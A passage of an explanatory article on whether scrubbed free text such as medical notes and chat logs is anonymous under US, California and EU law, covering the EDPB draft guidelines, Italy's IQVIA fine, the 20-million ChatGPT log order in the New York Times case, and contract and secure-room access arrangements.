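Expert Determination can cover attacks by language models, because the expert must consider what an anticipated recipient could do with reasonably available information. That seems to include using a search agent that costs a few dollars per person, but the regulation doesn't require the expert to run one. An expert who checks only age, sex and ZIP code could easily miss the pilot's accident. Running the full test would provide results for the required documentation.

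California's consumer privacy law sets different conditions, as Rijo explains. Information counts as de-identified only if it cannot reasonably be used to infer anything about a particular consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures against re-identification, promise publicly not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract to the same conditions. It may attempt re-identification only to test whether its de-identification process works. Taken literally, the condition about inference is hard to meet with free text, because language models can often guess a writer's sex or location.

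### Anonymous for whom?

In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data with names replaced by codes isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had replaced the names of a failed bank's shareholders and creditors with codes before sending their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board's draft follows the ruling in judging anonymity separately for each holder.

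The court held that the SRB still had to name Deloitte as a recipient, even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone. The duty to inform people applies when an organization collects their data, and at that point the SRB knew who they were. Similarly, a hospital that sends coded notes to an independent research institute would have to tell patients about the transfer, even if the notes were anonymous for the institute.

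As attacks improve, scrubbed text is anonymous for fewer recipients. If the institute could identify the pilot with an ordinary search agent, her note would be personal data for the institute too. The EDPB adds that if the institute is likely to pass the notes to someone who can identify her, they are personal data for both the institute and that person.

Its draft guidelines, which were open for comments until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), offer three criteria:

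- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a person.

Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further. Almost any detailed medical note will fail the first, because no two patients have the same story, so the decision will usually depend on whether someone could link the note to a name. The holder can assess this separately for each likely recipient or, more cautiously, ignore the differences between recipients.

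The EDPB says that if a dataset mixes anonymous and personal records and the holder doesn't handle them separately, the entire dataset counts as personal data. One identifiable patient can therefore affect the whole release, which is a strong reason to remove the pilot's note even if everyone else's is safe.

The board had already applied similar reasoning to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Its developer must show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, deliberately or by accident. The new draft adds that someone may learn new information about a person by prompting a model with what they already know about her. If someone described the pilot's job, disease and accident and the model added her drinking, it could fail the No Inference criterion without producing her name.

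In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. Under the proposal, data would not become personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone merely because a later recipient could. This conflicts with the board's view of onward transfers. The proposal isn't law, so data holders can't yet rely on it.

### Italy's fine on IQVIA

The Italian case shows how a regulator applies the existing test. IQVIA, a health data company, held records on about a million patients of 800 family doctors and used them for studies, some for drug companies. IQVIA said the data was anonymous, but according to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the Italian authority disagreed because each patient had a permanent code. The code linked years of diagnoses, prescriptions and vaccinations to the patient's birth year, sex and location,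 which made it possible to single people out.

IQVIA replied that the code was a meaningless string and that a k-anonymity assessment had found a low risk. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) explains that neither argument worked because a scrambled code still keeps all of one patient's records together, and k-anonymity covers only some of the details in them. The authority also held that the ability to re-identify patients was enough, whether or not IQVIA intended to use it.

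The *SRB* ruling didn't help IQVIA either. IQVIA had chosen the program that extracted the records, paid the software company and owned the database, so the authority treated it as responsible from the moment of collection, not as a recipient that saw only coded data.

The database also contained names, tax codes and addresses that doctors had typed into free-text fields and the extraction program hadn't removed. Direct identifiers remained for about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300, and about 3,080 of them also had health information in the database. IQVIA could have found this much simpler fault without a language model, by reading the complete records of a random sample of patients. A sample of 300 would have had a 64% chance of including at least one patient with direct identifiers, and a sample of 1,000 would have had a 97% chance.

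The authority gave IQVIA 120 days either to comply with the GDPR, if it wants to continue, or to have the doctors anonymize the records themselves. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserved the right to appeal.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A US copyright case raised the question of how far de-identification can protect chat logs sought as evidence. The New York Times and other publishers say OpenAI trained ChatGPT on their work without permission, and wanted to see how often it reproduced their articles. In July 2025 they asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personally identifiable and other private information removed, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The publishers accepted the offer but reserved the right to ask for more.

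OpenAI later wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, objected that the handover disregarded established privacy standards (The Decoder, *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Government that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect and keep so much data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*).

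Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang considered the scrubbing together with a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. The order's terms included "attorneys' eyes only", according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. That label normally keeps material from a party's own staff, so the Times's reporters couldn't search the chats for stories.

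The second protection matters because scrubbing is unlikely to make every conversation in such a large sample anonymous. If users could still be identified from only one log in 100,000, the sample would contain 200 such logs. Even if a test identified nobody in 3,000 random logs, the full sample could plausibly contain up to about 20,000 identifiable ones. Giving the logs to lawyers who could face penalties for misusing them is much less risky than releasing them to the public, though the order can't prevent a theft.

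Scrubbing may also have damaged the evidence. The publishers complained that OpenAI had redacted the sample, delivered in December 2025, so heavily that it was unusable. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, attributes the word "unusable" to the court, while Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, presents it as the plaintiffs' claim. News articles are full of names, places and dates, so a scrubber that masks these in ChatGPT's answers could hide the passages the publishers want to compare with their own text.

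Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing its search tools. They also allege that before the lawsuit OpenAI had a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations, Сизов reports. If true, this weakens OpenAI's argument that preparing logs would be too burdensome. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November.

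### Open release, contracts and secure rooms

A data holder that can't make text safe for everyone can restrict who sees it.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can use the data and check published findings | The holder can't withdraw copies when attacks improve |
| Release under contract | Approved researchers can work with their own tools | The holder may never learn of a breach |
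| Secure room | The holder controls the software, web access and results that leave | Access is slower and more expensive |

There is a good case for releasing a dataset openly when its text reveals little and many people need it. Researchers can repeat one another's work, and outsiders can find faults that the holder missed, as they did with Anthropic's interviews. But open release also lets anyone try to identify the people in the data, and a patient can't rely on everyone who succeeds to withhold the names.

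Contracts can forbid re-identification, onward sharing and the use of outside AI services, and they work best with recipients who have a reputation to lose. MIMIC and other collections of clinical notes require researchers to prove their credentials. But the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban like a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore the contract. The EDPB wants contracts to supplement technical protections, and all such measures to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable.

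Data shared under rules can also include information about people who never agreed to the sharing. The European Commission is deciding how Google's parent, Alphabet, must share search data with rival search engines. Talus (2026), writing as chair of the EDPB, noted that the planned anonymization covers only the people who typed the searches. Data protection law still applies to anyone else whose personal data is shared, such as a person named in a query. Talus also warned that the measures might not be enough to anonymize data in other settings.

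In a secure room, which may be a remote computer system, researchers use the data on the holder's machines and take away only approved results. This stops them from copying the pilot's note or searching the web for her accident. The holder still has to check the results, because totals that look harmless can reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers together earn €550,000, and another report shows that five of them together earn €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

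These protections depend on the holder following its own rules. In May 2026 the French regulator fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million, partly because it had not followed safeguards for two authorized health data warehouses, according to CNIL's *Health data* (2026).

Blocking web access also doesn't remove all outside information if researchers bring in a large language model. Some models in Wen and Li's test named people without searching the web. The operators of a secure room should therefore test any model they admit as they would any other attacker.

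A hospital can combine these arrangements. It could publish heavily edited notes for general use, leaving out the pilot's, and let approved researchers who study Fabry disease read the more detailed version in a secure room.
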